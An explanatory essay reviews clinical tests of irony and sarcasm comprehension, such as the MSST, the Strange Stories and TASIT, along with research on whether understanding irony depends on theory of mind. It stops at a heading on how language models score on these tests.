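# What clinical tests of irony comprehension can and cannot reveal about machine theory of mind

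## What do clinical tests of irony ask, and why were they made?

Clinical tests of irony comprehension are sets of short stories, or sometimes filmed scenes, in which a character says something he or she plainly does not believe. The person taking the test has to explain what the character thought or meant. Psychologists and psychiatrists have developed these tests since the 1990s for autistic children and adults and for people with schizophrenia, brain injury or dementia. Many people in these groups handle vocabulary and grammar well but still misread what others intend.

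A typical item comes from the Metaphor and Sarcasm Scenario Test (MSST), a ten-question Japanese test for schoolchildren. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool* (Yakura, 2023) reproduces the English wording. An old lady walks into an old man's unkempt, overgrown garden and remarks, "oh, what a beautiful garden it is!" The child is asked whether the old lady thinks the garden is tidy, lovely, messy or spacious, with "don't know" as a fifth option, and the correct answer is "messy".

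### The inferences behind one remark

Reaching that answer seems to take several steps. The child has to remember that the garden is a mess and work out what the old lady believes. She can see the weeds, and most people like a garden to look cared for, so she presumably does not find it beautiful and is not saying what she believes. But she might be flattering the old man or sparing his feelings. To hear the remark as ironic, the child must also infer that she disapproves and is making fun of the garden or its owner. The child must also understand that she expects her listener to notice that she does not mean it, whereas a liar hopes the listener will not notice.

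The multiple-choice question covers only the old lady's opinion of the garden. None of the options concerns her attitude to the old man or what she expects him to understand. "Messy" is also a true description of the garden, so a child could pick it without thinking about the old lady.

Iwata, Hashimoto and colleagues (2016), in *Usability of the metaphor and sarcasm scenario test for pragmatic skill evaluation*, describe an eleven-year-old boy who had a very high verbal comprehension score on a standard intelligence test. He got four of the five metaphor questions right, but none of the five sarcasm questions. He noticed that the speakers' words didn't match the facts, but kept looking for facts that would make the words sincere. In one story, a girl enters a room littered with waste paper and tells its owner that he always keeps it tidy. The boy asked how she could say such a thing, wondered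 whether the owner was in the middle of cleaning, and finally answered that she thought the room was tidy. When a character praised a pair of shoes full of holes, he supposed that the colour or pattern might be nice, or that somebody famous might once have owned them. One case is limited evidence, but it suggests that a child can notice the mismatch and still not understand what it means.

### Irony, pragmatics and theory of mind

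Verbal irony means saying something one does not believe, usually to express a critical or mocking attitude, and expecting the listener to notice. Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a person or something they did, so the old lady is being sarcastic if her target is the old man's gardening. Both belong to pragmatics, the part of language understanding that involves working out what a speaker means from their words and the context. Pragmatics also covers hints. For example, a friend near a closed window who mentions that the room is a bit hot probably wants somebody to open it.

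Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) use that example to introduce theory of mind in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Theory of mind, or mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. More precisely, it is a family of connected abilities, and psychologists have devised dozens of tasks to test different ones. They also classify mental states by how deeply they are nested. A first-order state is what someone thinks, such as the old lady's belief that the garden is messy. A second-order state is what someone thinks another person thinks, such as her belief that the old man knows it is messy. Her expectation that he will recognise her real opinion is one level deeper.

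How much of this a listener needs depends on what irony is, and theorists disagree about that. On an older view, which goes back to the philosophers Paul Grice and John Searle, the listener takes the literal meaning first, finds that it does not fit, and replaces it with another. *Distinction between the literal and intended meanings of sentences*, by Uchiyama, Saito and colleagues, discusses this view as the standard pragmatic model. The model explains how a listener gets from "beautiful" to "messy", but not why a speaker would say the opposite of what they think.

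Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic account offers an answer. An ironic speaker echoes a thought or remark from somebody else, or from people in general, while distancing herself from it. The old lady may be echoing something the old man once said about his garden, or the common hope that a garden will be beautiful. The account also explains why ironic praise is more common than ironic blame. Speakers can always echo hopes and standards, but "what a dreadful garden", said in a well-kept one, doesn't work as irony unless somebody had predicted a mess. To understand irony in this way, a listener has to recognise the speaker's attitude towards a thought, often another person's, which requires going beyond first-order mental states.

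Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig defended a pretence account instead. In Yakura's summary, the ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person and expects the listener to recognise the insincerity. The old lady plays a visitor foolish enough to admire weeds. Her listener has to distinguish her from the person she is playing and understand that she wants him to do so. The account fits the exaggerated voice people often use when being sarcastic, and it does not require anyone to have held or voiced the thought beforehand.

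On either account, someone who cannot work out what speakers believe and intend should have trouble with irony. Irony attracted clinicians for this reason, but whether people reason this way when they understand an ironic remark is an empirical question.

### Why simpler tests were not enough

The first tests of theory of mind in autism used false beliefs rather than irony. A character leaves the room, someone then moves an object, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. In a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, 80 percent of the autistic participants failed such a test, while 80 percent of typically developing four-year-olds and of participants with intellectual disabilities passed.

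The remaining fifth were a puzzle because some autistic people passed the first-order test, and even second-order ones, but still had marked social difficulties in daily life. Happé (1994), in *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind*, considered two kinds of explanation. These people might have a genuine theory of mind, acquired late or accompanied by some other impairment. Or they might have "hacked out" a strategy that solved the test problems without any grasp of mental states, but didn't work in ordinary life, where nobody spells out who has seen what.

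Second-order tests also have a ceiling at a mental age of about six, as *Another advanced test of theory of mind* notes, so passing one does not show that an adult's abilities are intact. Sarcasm seemed to offer a harder test. In *The Mind Behind the Message*, Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter gave a series of tasks to 184 children aged three to twelve, some typically developing and others deaf or autistic. A new sarcasm task formed a reliable sixth step, harder than the five on an existing theory-of-mind scale.

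### The main instruments

A clinical instrument is a test with fixed items, scoring rules and human reference data, made to detect or describe an impairment. The most relevant ones differ considerably in what the respondent has to do, and irony is only a small part of several.

Happé's **Strange Stories** test has 24 short stories, two for each of twelve reasons why people say things that are not literally true or act in puzzling ways, including lies, white lies, jokes, double bluffs and sarcasm. In one irony story, a mother spends a long time cooking her daughter Ann's favourite meal. Ann keeps watching television and does not thank her, and the mother says crossly, "That's what I call politeness!" The examiner asks whether what the mother said was true and then why she said it. The first question checks comprehension, and the examiner rereads the story if the answer is wrong. The answer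 to the second question earns the point if it suits the context. The examiner also notes whether it refers to a mental state ("she's cross") or a physical one. The scoring takes judgment, but a second rater who did not know the diagnoses agreed with the first on 92 to 100 percent of answers, depending on the type of story.

The 18 autistic participants who had passed first-order tests averaged 15.7 out of 24, compared with 21.0 for typically developing children with a mean age of eight and a half. They used mental-state words about as often as the children did, but chose the wrong ones. One autistic participant who had passed even the second-order tests said that Ann's mother spoke as she did "not to shock her daughter". Everybody found six further stories about purely physical events so easy that Happé could not use them for a fair comparison. *Revisiting the Strange Stories*, a 2009 revision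 by White, Hill and colleagues, supplied control stories of matched difficulty.

Clinicians still use stories of this type. *Examining Specific Theory-of-Mind Aspects in Amnestic and Non-Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment*, from 2025, includes one that closely resembles the tale of Ann, about a girl who is too absorbed in a video game to thank her mother for a dessert. The respondent gets one point for saying that the mother's remark was untrue and up to two for explaining it, but earns the second of those two only by correctly naming the kind of remark.

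Adachi, Koeda and colleagues made the **MSST**, the test with the garden item, to distinguish young autistic children without intellectual disability from children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (AD/HD), who can behave much like them (*The metaphor and sarcasm scenario test*, 2004). The child answers five metaphor and five sarcasm questions, each worth one point and with five options. The vocabulary comes from textbooks for the first three school years, and each sarcasm question has a wrong option that takes the remark literally. Iwata and colleagues bring together mean scores from the test's two early studies. One of the groups had Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for autistic people without marked delays in language or intelligence. American psychiatry merged it into autism spectrum disorder in 2013.

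| Group | Metaphor (out of 5) | Sarcasm (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asperger syndrome (former diagnosis), 66 children | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| High-functioning autism, 20 children | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| AD/HD, 37 children | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary schoolchildren, 199 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

In these averages, the Asperger group and the ordinary schoolchildren both score 0.8 of a point lower on sarcasm than on metaphor, though the schoolchildren do better on both halves. Commentators nevertheless often describe good metaphor comprehension with poor sarcasm comprehension as the mark of Asperger syndrome. The sarcasm score does separate the Asperger group from the children with AD/HD, as Adachi and colleagues intended. The metaphor questions are useful mainly as a check on language. *Application of the Metaphor and Sarcasm Scenario Test (MSST)* (Yamada, 2019) compared 147 autistic children with 593 others and found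 that, among the autistic children, verbal IQ correlated with the metaphor score, while IQ was only weakly related to the sarcasm score.

Rhiannon Corcoran and colleagues devised the **Hinting Task** in the 1990s for people with schizophrenia. It consists of ten short exchanges that end in a hint, and the respondent has to say what the speaker really means. In one, a man who is late for an interview tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is creased. A correct answer earns two points, or one point if the respondent needs a second, broader hint. The speakers are indirect but sincere, so the task tests understanding of intentions but not of irony.

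The **Faux Pas test** measures whether people recognise a faux pas, which is close to the reverse of irony because the speaker means the words sincerely and does not realise that they will hurt. In one story from Stone and Baron-Cohen's *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Adult Version)* (1998), Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Ten such stories are mixed with ten in which nobody says anything awkward. The examiner asks whether anyone said something they should not have said, who said it, why it was wrong, why the speaker said it, what the speaker knew, and how the listener felt, along with two questions about the plot. An answer about the speaker's reasons scores zero if the respondent believes the insult was deliberate, and the examiner excludes any story whose plot the respondent misunderstood.

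The manual has clinicians report a separate score for each kind of question, because a single total is "not likely to be the most informative measure". This is based on Stone's finding that even patients with severe brain injuries who misjudged the speaker's intention could say how the victim felt. The adult stories build on a children's version, which *Recognition of faux pas by normally developing children* introduced for ages seven to eleven, when most children have long since passed the simpler tests.

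The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT) uses filmed scenes instead of written stories. Skye McDonald and colleagues made it chiefly for adults with brain injuries, but others have since used it with other groups. Ludlow, Chadwick and colleagues, for example, used one part to compare 22 children with AD/HD with 22 typically developing children. Actors perform the same dialogue sincerely in one scene and sarcastically in another. When a man says he could see a film another dozen times, the viewer must judge whether he means it from his voice, face and gestures alone. The format may affect the results. *The importance of being apt*, a paper on language in Alzheimer's disease, reports that two studies using these films found no impairment of sarcasm comprehension in patients, while a study using a multiple-choice test found a clear impairment. The studies tested different patients, so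 the format may not fully explain the difference.

The **Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS)** is a broader battery for adults with conditions such as schizophrenia, traumatic brain injury or neurodegenerative disease. It yields a profile of communication skills rather than a theory-of-mind score. *A Test for the Assessment of Pragmatic Abilities and Cognitive Substrates (APACS)* lists tasks on connected discourse and tasks on idioms, metaphors, proverbs and humour, but not irony. It explains that the battery combines these tasks because different parts of pragmatics may draw on different cognitive skills.

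### Norms and validation

A raw score means little without norms, the scores of a reference group with which an examiner compares an individual's result. O'Hare, Bremner and colleagues (2009), in *A clinical assessment tool for advanced theory of mind performance*, gave the Strange Stories to 140 typically developing children aged five to twelve, so that a clinician can compare a seven-year-old with other seven-year-olds. It is less clear whether the MSST has norms. Yakura calls it a standardized test, but Iwata and colleagues, who used it with a child in their care, state that it is not.

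Norms are also specific to one version of a test. In the Japanese version of the garden question, one option repeats the old lady's word *kirei*, which can mean either "beautiful" or "clean", and another absurdly describes the garden as a beautiful woman. The English version uses "tidy" and "lovely" instead, which gives English-speaking children two options close to the literal meaning rather than one.

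Besides norms, a test needs construct validity, the degree to which its score reflects the ability it is said to measure. No single experiment establishes this, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. For example, in *The Physical and Mental Metaphors (PMM) task and its validation in schizophrenia*, Bischetti, Bambini and colleagues (2026) gave a short test of metaphors about people's physical and mental traits to 143 patients with schizophrenia and 57 people without the condition. People who did well on some items tended to do well on the others, and the items grouped as the theory behind the test predicts. Patients' scores correlated strongly with results on APACS and with symptoms such as difficulty in abstract thinking, but only weakly with theory of mind and general cognition. The task was also highly effective at distinguishing patients from controls, and people with a pragmatic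 deficit on APACS from people without one.

This is good evidence for a quick test of figurative language in schizophrenia. It also shows that a pragmatic test can identify patients very well while having little to do with theory of mind, at least when the test uses metaphors.

### Screening and measuring

Telling patients from controls is different from measuring an ability across all possible respondents. To separate two groups, a test needs only items on which the groups score differently, for whatever reason. A thermometer can separate many people with flu from healthy people without measuring the virus. To measure an ability, a test must produce scores that rise and fall with that ability, and with little else, in everyone who takes it.

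The two aims favour different test designs. For screening, it helps if unimpaired people find the items easy, because then a mistake stands out. Happé wrote her stories so that the comparison groups would interpret each in only one way, and ten adult volunteers, most of them students, averaged 23.7 out of 24, with nobody below 22. But the stories can hardly rank those ten adults by social insight, and a perfect score shows only that the respondent avoided the mistakes the stories were written to bring out. Banerjee and Watling (2005) similarly object that the simpler tasks cannot explain why older schoolchildren differ widely in how they behave and get on with their peers, since nearly all of these children get full marks.

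Clinicians also use other knowledge to interpret a score. When an autistic teenager misreads the story of Ann and her mother, the examiner knows the teenager's history and language level, and how other people with the same diagnosis tend to answer, which narrows down what the mistake could mean. The same answer from someone outside the groups that researchers have studied, such as an adult from a very different culture, could have a different cause. Correct answers are also hard to interpret, and the worry about "hacked out" strategies had shown this long before anyone gave these stories to a computer.

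A language model is a computer program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers give it a clinical test by typing in the story, the questions and any answer options, then scoring its replies by the rules used for people. Strachan and colleagues ran each test in fifteen separate chats so that the model carried nothing over from one attempt to the next.

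## Does understanding irony require people to reason about the speaker's mind?

An irony score is evidence about theory of mind only if people use theory of mind to understand irony. Mazzarella and Noveck (2021), in *Pragmatics and mind reading*, describe a growing consensus that a listener must attribute both first- and second-order mental states to an ironic speaker. They consider the role of theory of mind in metaphor and most other indirect language still highly controversial. Evidence from autistic people, children, patients with brain damage and brain scans gives fairly good support to the claim that theory of mind helps people understand irony, but weaker support to the claim that an irony test measures theory of mind.

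### Similes, metaphors and irony in autism

A year before she published the Strange Stories, Happé tested the link in *Communicative Competence and Theory of Mind in Autism* (1993). She started from relevance theory, the general account of communication that includes Sperber and Wilson's echoic view of irony. On this account, understanding similes, metaphors and irony requires increasingly complex theory of mind. A listener can take "he is like a lion" as a plain comparison, without considering the speaker's thoughts. "He is a lion" is literally false, so the listener needs first-order theory of mind to treat it as a loose expression of something the speaker thinks. An ironic remark expresses an attitude to another thought, so understanding it requires second-order theory of mind.

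Happé therefore predicted that autistic people who failed false-belief tests would understand only similes, those who passed first-order tests would also understand metaphors, and only those who passed second-order tests would understand irony. The results of her three experiments mostly fitted this prediction.

Later evidence has weakened the prediction about metaphor. Mazzarella and Noveck cite 2005 work by Norbury in which false-belief scores did not predict metaphor comprehension once the analysis controlled for participants' knowledge of word meanings. The prediction about irony has held up better, but autistic people who pass second-order tests also tend to be older and more verbally able than those who fail, so the correlation does not show which of these differences matters.

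### Telling lies from jokes

Comparing irony with lying gives a sharper test. *Can Adolescents With Williams Syndrome Tell the Difference Between Lies and Jokes?* (Sullivan, Winner and Tager-Flusberg, 2003) used a story about a boy called Frank who has not cleaned up his dishes. His grandfather has seen them, but Frank says something false about the job. He is lying if he doesn't know that his grandfather saw the dishes, and joking if he does. His words contradict the facts in both versions, so people can tell the lie from the joke only by working out what Frank thinks his grandfather knows.

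Winner, Brownell and colleagues (1998), in *Distinguishing Lies from Jokes*, gave stories of this kind to 13 patients with right-hemisphere brain damage and to a comparison group without brain damage. The patients were worse at telling lies from jokes and on one of two measures of second-order belief. In both groups, performance on second-order beliefs correlated strongly with performance on lies and jokes. This is probably the most direct evidence that the two abilities are related. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because this type of task asks about beliefs and jokes in the same stories, so somebody who loses track of a story will tend to get both wrong.

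Winner and colleagues thought that a fragile grasp of second-order beliefs explained some of the patients' difficulties, and that the underlying problem was not limited to damage in the right hemisphere. Giora and colleagues (2000) found support for the second point. Patients with damage on either side of the brain had trouble understanding sarcasm, and the size of the damage mattered only in certain areas of the left frontal lobe.

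Sullivan and colleagues' results show why a low score is hard to interpret. They tested 39 young people: 16 with Williams syndrome, 11 with Prader–Willi syndrome and 12 with intellectual disability of unknown cause. Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that often leaves people sociable and talkative despite an intellectual disability. The researchers asked whether Frank was lying or just kidding, and whether he knew that his grandfather knew about the dishes.

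| Group | Passed second-order questions | Classified all lies and jokes correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Williams syndrome (16) | 7 | 0 |
| Prader–Willi syndrome (11) | 7 | 2 |
| Intellectual disability of unknown cause (12) | 8 | 2 |

At least 18 of the 22 participants who could say what Frank knew about his grandfather's knowledge still could not sort the stories into lies and jokes. Most participants called every false remark a lie. A clinician who saw only their answers about lies and jokes might conclude that nearly all of them lacked a second-order theory of mind, and would be wrong about more than half of them.

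Typically developing children go through a similar stage. In most of the studies that Sullivan and colleagues review, children understand complex mental states about two years before they can tell lies from jokes. The researchers conclude that this understanding is necessary but not sufficient for telling the two apart. A child may know what Frank believes but not yet have learned that people sometimes say false things for fun.

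The kind of mistake can also matter more than the number of mistakes. Children who fail the task usually take the jokes for lies, while Winner and colleagues' patients were just as likely to take lies for jokes as jokes for lies. This difference suggests that the two groups went wrong in different ways, but a total score would not show it.

### Brain activity during irony

Brain imaging can show what happens while people read an ironic remark. *Neural evidence that utterance-processing entails mentalizing* (Spotorno, Koun and colleagues, 2012) used pairs of stories that end in the same sentence. In one pair, an opera singer says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance!" after an evening that went either very badly or very well. According to Medical Xpress' *Irony seen through the eye of MRI* (2012), twenty participants each read 18 stories in the scanner, some in the ironic version and some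 in the literal one, without knowing that the study was about irony.

The team looked at the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus, and the places where the temporal and parietal lobes meet on each side of the brain. Earlier research, mostly with non-verbal tasks, had linked these areas to thinking about other minds. As the team had predicted, this network was more active when the key sentence was ironic. A further analysis linked its activity to language processing. Seven earlier scanning studies of irony had produced very different results, but some later work agrees with the team's findings. *Understanding Sarcasm's Neural Correlates Through a Novel fMRI Spanish Paradigm* (Vassolo, Ocampo and Elizalde, 2025) reports that sarcasm activates areas involved in theory of mind, along with a mainly left-hemisphere network for language and meaning.

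These results fit the theory but don't establish it. The same brain areas also contribute to memory and attention, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is thinking about beliefs. The ironic version of a story also differs from the literal one because the singer's words clash with what the reader has just learned. Readers might also understand the irony first and think about the singer's feelings afterwards. Spotorno and colleagues planned a much stronger test of whether people could still detect irony while the network was artificially switched off. *Neural integration of affective prosodic and semantic cues*, from 2026, still describes the interaction between the language and mentalizing networks as unclear.

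In *Theory of mind predicts conversational success in early right hemisphere stroke recovery*, Suazo, Blake and Schnur (2026) tested 33 people, typically five days after a stroke, and 16 others of similar age and education. Each participant talked with a researcher to find the differences between two pictures. Success in this task correlated with the ability to work out another person's perspective, as measured by a nonverbal false-belief test. The study did not involve irony, but its measure of theory of mind did not depend on understanding language, which avoids a problem with story tests.

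### How much of the score is language?

A person can misunderstand an irony story because of a limited vocabulary rather than a failure to reason about the speaker's mind. In 2018 Kalandadze and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, on how well autistic people understand figurative language. Autistic participants did worse overall than the comparison groups. The gap was large in studies that matched the groups by age, but according to *Verbal and Figural Creativity in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, the groups performed similarly when they had similar vocabulary and grammar. *Online Metaphor Comprehension in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes an earlier study by Norbury, which also found no impairment in figurative language among autistic children and adolescents whose vocabulary and grammar were in the normal range.

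Figurative language also includes metaphors and idioms, which may depend more on vocabulary than irony does. In *Metaphor Comprehension in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Kalandadze, Braeken and colleagues (2021) studied metaphor and again concluded that core language skills matter. We can't assume that this result fully applies to irony.

Children learn about other people's thoughts partly through conversation, so language and theory of mind tend to develop together. If researchers match groups by selecting autistic people with excellent language, they may also select those who are best at mentalizing. If the gap between groups then disappears, language may have caused it, or matching may have removed part of the difference the researchers wanted to study.

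*Atypical pattern of irony comprehension in autistic children* separates ironic criticism, which uses positive words to make a negative point, as in the garden story, from ironic compliments, which use negative words to make a positive one. Scores on first-order tests correlated with comprehension of both kinds. Scores on second-order tests correlated with comprehension of ironic compliments but not ironic criticism, which correlated with language ability. Clinical tests consist almost entirely of ironic criticism, so they may use the kind of irony that depends least on second-order reasoning. However, the sample was small, so the absent correlation is weak evidence.

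The children in that study also fell into two clusters. Eighteen understood irony very poorly and six got nearly everything right, so an average for the whole group would describe hardly any of them.

### Do the tests agree with one another?

If irony tests and false-belief tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should do well on the other. In *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts*, Bosco and Gabbatore (2017) showed 120 children aged three to eight short videos of sincere, deceitful and ironic remarks, and gave them first- and second-order theory-of-mind tasks. The scores correlated, but in a closer analysis, first-order ability helped explain the children's performance on deceit but not on irony, and second-order ability had no effect on any of the three kinds of remark. This contradicts the simple prediction that children understand irony once they can reason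 about second-order beliefs.

Research on schizophrenia is no more consistent. *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap* (Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore, 2018) describes two similar studies with opposite results. In one, a false-belief task with picture cards predicted how well patients understood irony but not metaphor. In the other, false-belief scores correlated with metaphor but not with irony. Some patients with schizophrenia have trouble with pragmatics and no detectable problem with theory of mind. Researchers have found the opposite pattern in people with bulimia or alcoholism.

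Bosco and colleagues also point out that many researchers reason in a circle, using irony, hints or the Strange Stories to measure theory of mind and then reporting that theory of mind correlates with pragmatic ability. Two such tests would correlate even if neither involved much mentalizing. Bosco and colleagues therefore want separate tasks for the two abilities, which they think overlap but are not identical.

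Theory-of-mind tests don't agree especially well with one another either. Warnell and Redcay gave a range of them to children and adults and found little coherence among the results (*Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, 2019). In *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019), Gernsbacher and Yergeau argue that some classic results have failed to replicate, that the tests do not converge, and that the scores do not account for autistic traits or for how people behave with others. They also consider the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind harmful to autistic people. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) notes that many of these tests assume non-autistic social norms, so someone might lose points for having different expectations about politeness rather than for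 misjudging what a character thinks.

Part of the disagreement may come from measurement error. Reliability is how consistent a test's results are. Bosco and colleagues quote a reliability of 0.65 for the Strange Stories in healthy children, measured by Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is higher when people who do well on some items also do well on the others, and values between 0.60 and 0.70 are at best minimally acceptable. The Strange Stories cover twelve different situations, so a modest alpha is not surprising. But low reliability limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. In classical test theory, the expected correlation between two tests is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two abilities correlate at 0.6 and each test has a reliability of 0.65, the scores should correlate at only about 0.39.

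The Social Cognition Psychometric Evaluation (SCOPE) project compared several tests for use in schizophrenia treatment trials. In the project's final report in 2018, Pinkham, Harvey and Penn recommended the Hinting Task but found TASIT somewhat weaker and in need of further study. Such trials require scores that remain stable without treatment and relate to how patients manage in daily life, and a test can meet both requirements even if no one knows exactly which ability it measures.

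There is also a theoretical reason why the scores might diverge. Mazzarella and Noveck distinguish two ways in which understanding language could depend on mindreading. People might use one general ability both to predict where somebody will look for a lost object and to work out what somebody means. Or they might have a specialised ability for communication that works partly independently of other mindreading. In the second case, a person could interpret speech well and still do badly on other tests of mindreading.

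Mazzarella and Noveck favour the specialised ability, but they think understanding irony also draws on other abilities. They build on Sperber's description of three strategies for interpreting speech. A naively optimistic listener accepts the first interpretation that seems relevant enough, without representing the speaker's thoughts. A cautious listener allows that the speaker may be mistaken about what is relevant. A sophisticated listener also considers what the speaker might want the listener to think. Irony seems to require the sophisticated strategy, because an ironic speaker does not expect to be believed. Ordinary remarks, and perhaps many hints, may require much less reasoning about the speaker's mind. *Language in autism* makes a similar division and places irony in "social pragmatics", the part that depends on other people's perspectives.

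If this is right, one overall score for pragmatics or for theory of mind makes little sense. Understanding irony would use both abilities, in proportions that might vary with the person and the test item.

### Right answers without mindreading

A test question about irony may not require mentalizing, even if understanding irony in conversation does. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) propose two conditions for a valid test. It should require respondents to represent a mental state, so that simpler processes cannot produce the right answer, and to keep the other person's mental state separate from their own. Quesque and Rossetti argue that many widely used tasks fail at least one of these conditions.

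The garden question appears to fail both, since a child can answer it by giving his or her own opinion of the garden.

Miklós Gyori, whose work Au-Yeung's doctoral thesis describes in detail, called the simpler route a reality-based short-cut. The respondent notices that a remark contradicts the facts and assumes the speaker means the opposite. In Gyori's 2006 study, autistic participants answered questions about irony less accurately than the comparison group, but better than expected. Their scores were unrelated to their results on first- and second-order false-belief tests, and Gyori suspected some were using the short-cut.

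To find out, Gyori wrote stories in which the short-cut gives the wrong answer. In one, John's brother promises to help him build a house, but John waits all morning and nobody comes. After John goes home disappointed, the brother arrives and works on the house. When they next meet, John says, "You have really helped me a lot." The remark is true, so a respondent who only compares words with facts should take it as sincere. But John doesn't know it is true, and he means it ironically. To answer correctly, the respondent has to set aside what they know and consider what John believes.

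Many autistic participants passed, and very few showed the pattern of answers the short-cut predicts. This is evidence for mentalizing in people whom many researchers would have expected to lack it. Gyori did not test a comparison group, so it is unknown whether non-autistic people would have done better or reached their answers in the same way.

In *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control*, Kissine discusses two studies in which autistic participants successfully chose between an ironic and a literal interpretation. The ironic remarks clashed with the context, and actors spoke them in a distinctive tone of voice, so participants could succeed by rejecting the literal meaning without working out what the speaker intended. A good score on such a task therefore neither supports nor contradicts the theory that understanding irony requires reasoning about the speaker's mind.

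There is also no reason to think that only autistic people take short-cuts. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations*, published in 2025, calls irony probably the clearest case in which mentalizing seems inevitable. If somebody praises a T-shirt that they obviously dislike, the listener must work out whether the remark is sarcastic or a kind lie. But the paper adds that hearers do not necessarily reason this way every time they recognise sarcasm, particularly where shallower processing is enough. An adult who has heard "oh, great" after many small accidents may know what it means without thinking about the speaker's mind.

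### The eye-tracking study behind the irony items

*Processing of Written Irony in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Au-Yeung, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2015) compared how autistic and non-autistic adults read ironic remarks. When Strachan and colleagues later compared people with language models, they took their irony items from this study, so its results bear on what those items can measure.

The researchers recruited 42 adults and analysed data from 18 autistic and 19 non-autistic participants. Average IQ was 120 in the autistic group and 119 in the other. The autistic participants were older, with a mean age of 32 compared with 24. Everyone read 36 short passages, half of them ironic, mixed with 32 unrelated ones. In one passage, John and Mary are in a newspaper office, reading a huge pile of either hate mail or fan mail. John says, "Obviously our readers liked your story." In the final sentence,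 Mary is surprised that so few people, or so many, liked her article.

A yes-or-no question followed a third of the passages, so each participant got six questions about ironic remarks and six about literal ones. For the newspaper story, the question was whether John thought the readers liked the story.

| Group | Correct on ironic passages (out of 6) | Correct on literal passages (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
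| Autistic adults, 18 | 3.89 (65%) | 5.28 (88%) |
| Non-autistic adults, 19 | 4.84 (81%) | 5.47 (91%) |

Both groups found the ironic passages harder, by a statistically significant margin. The groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.118), and there was no significant evidence that irony caused the autistic group extra difficulty (p = 0.220). Au-Yeung and colleagues concluded that the autistic participants were as able to understand irony as the other group.

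The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. The autistic group scored 16 percentage points lower on irony and only three points lower on literal passages, and the published article mentions that the numerical gap was larger for irony. With six questions and fewer than 20 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. The means and standard deviations are compatible with anything from a tiny advantage for the autistic group to a disadvantage of about two of the six questions. Guessing would average three correct answers, so the autistic group's 3.89 was not very far above chance.

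Eye-tracking showed that both groups spent about a tenth of a second longer in total on a remark when it was ironic. They also reread the text more after reaching the final sentence of an ironic passage. This suggests that autistic readers noticed the clash between the remark and its context, contrary to a theory that autistic people concentrate on details and make little use of context. The autistic participants spent more time rereading overall, but the increase was similar for ironic and literal passages. Au-Yeung and colleagues suspected, but had not tested, that these participants wanted to be sure of their interpretation because a question might follow.

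Neither measure clearly showed a difficulty specific to irony. Accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups, and reading times differed on literal passages too. If reading time is the only reliable difference, a test that records only answers will miss it. The lack of a clear difference in accuracy could mean that these autistic adults understood irony well, that there were too few questions to reveal a difficulty, or that some participants found the answers another way.

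Participants can certainly answer the question about the newspaper story without reasoning about John's mind. In the ironic version, John thinks the readers disliked the article, and the hate mail and the final sentence both show that they did. In the literal version, he thinks they liked it, and he is right again. A participant could ignore John's remark in both versions and answer correctly by reporting what the readers thought. To get the ironic version wrong, a participant has to take John's words at face value. So the question can detect literal interpretation, but a correct answer doesn't show that the participant thought about John's mind.

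The study also left out much of what people use to recognise irony in daily life. *Attenuated impression of irony* (Nuber, Jacob and colleagues, 2018) found that autistic adults were less likely to hear irony when a speaker's words did not match the tone or expression. This was unrelated to how many autistic traits they reported. *Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorders Do Not Use Social Stereotypes in Irony Comprehension* (Zalla, Amsellem and colleagues, 2014) found that non-autistic listeners considered whether a speaker's occupation had a reputation for sarcasm, but autistic adults did not. Even perfect scores on short written passages would not rule out these difficulties.

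### What an irony score supports in a person

The safest inference from a low score is that the person misunderstood these particular remarks under these conditions. If the person remembers the plot and does well on control stories of similar difficulty, poor memory and weak language become less likely explanations. Comparing the score with those of people of the same age and background can show whether it is unusual. If the person passes these checks and the score is unusually low, a clinician has good reason to expect some trouble with sarcasm outside the test and to ask the patient and family about it.

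A person who misunderstands irony does not necessarily have a theory-of-mind deficit. Sullivan and colleagues' participants could often report what Frank knew but still called his joke a lie. A separate false-belief test, preferably one that uses little language, can help show whether the person has such a deficit, though a normal result would not rule out subtler problems.

A high score makes a severe difficulty with simple written irony unlikely. Clinicians usually go further and assume that a patient who correctly explains the story of Ann and her mother has thought about the mother's feelings. This is reasonable for most people, because they have similar brains, grow up among other people, and usually begin to understand false beliefs before they understand irony. Most adults can also describe what an ironic speaker thinks when asked. This evidence comes mostly from what psychologists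 already know about people rather than from the test itself, just as a missing knee jerk suggests nerve damage only because doctors know how human legs work.

The assumption is less secure for people who may have learned to interpret irony in an unusual way, and Gyori had to write a new kind of story to examine it. The tests also correlate weakly, so a high score does little to predict how well someone will judge a friend's false belief or a stranger's motives.

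## How have language models scored on these tests?

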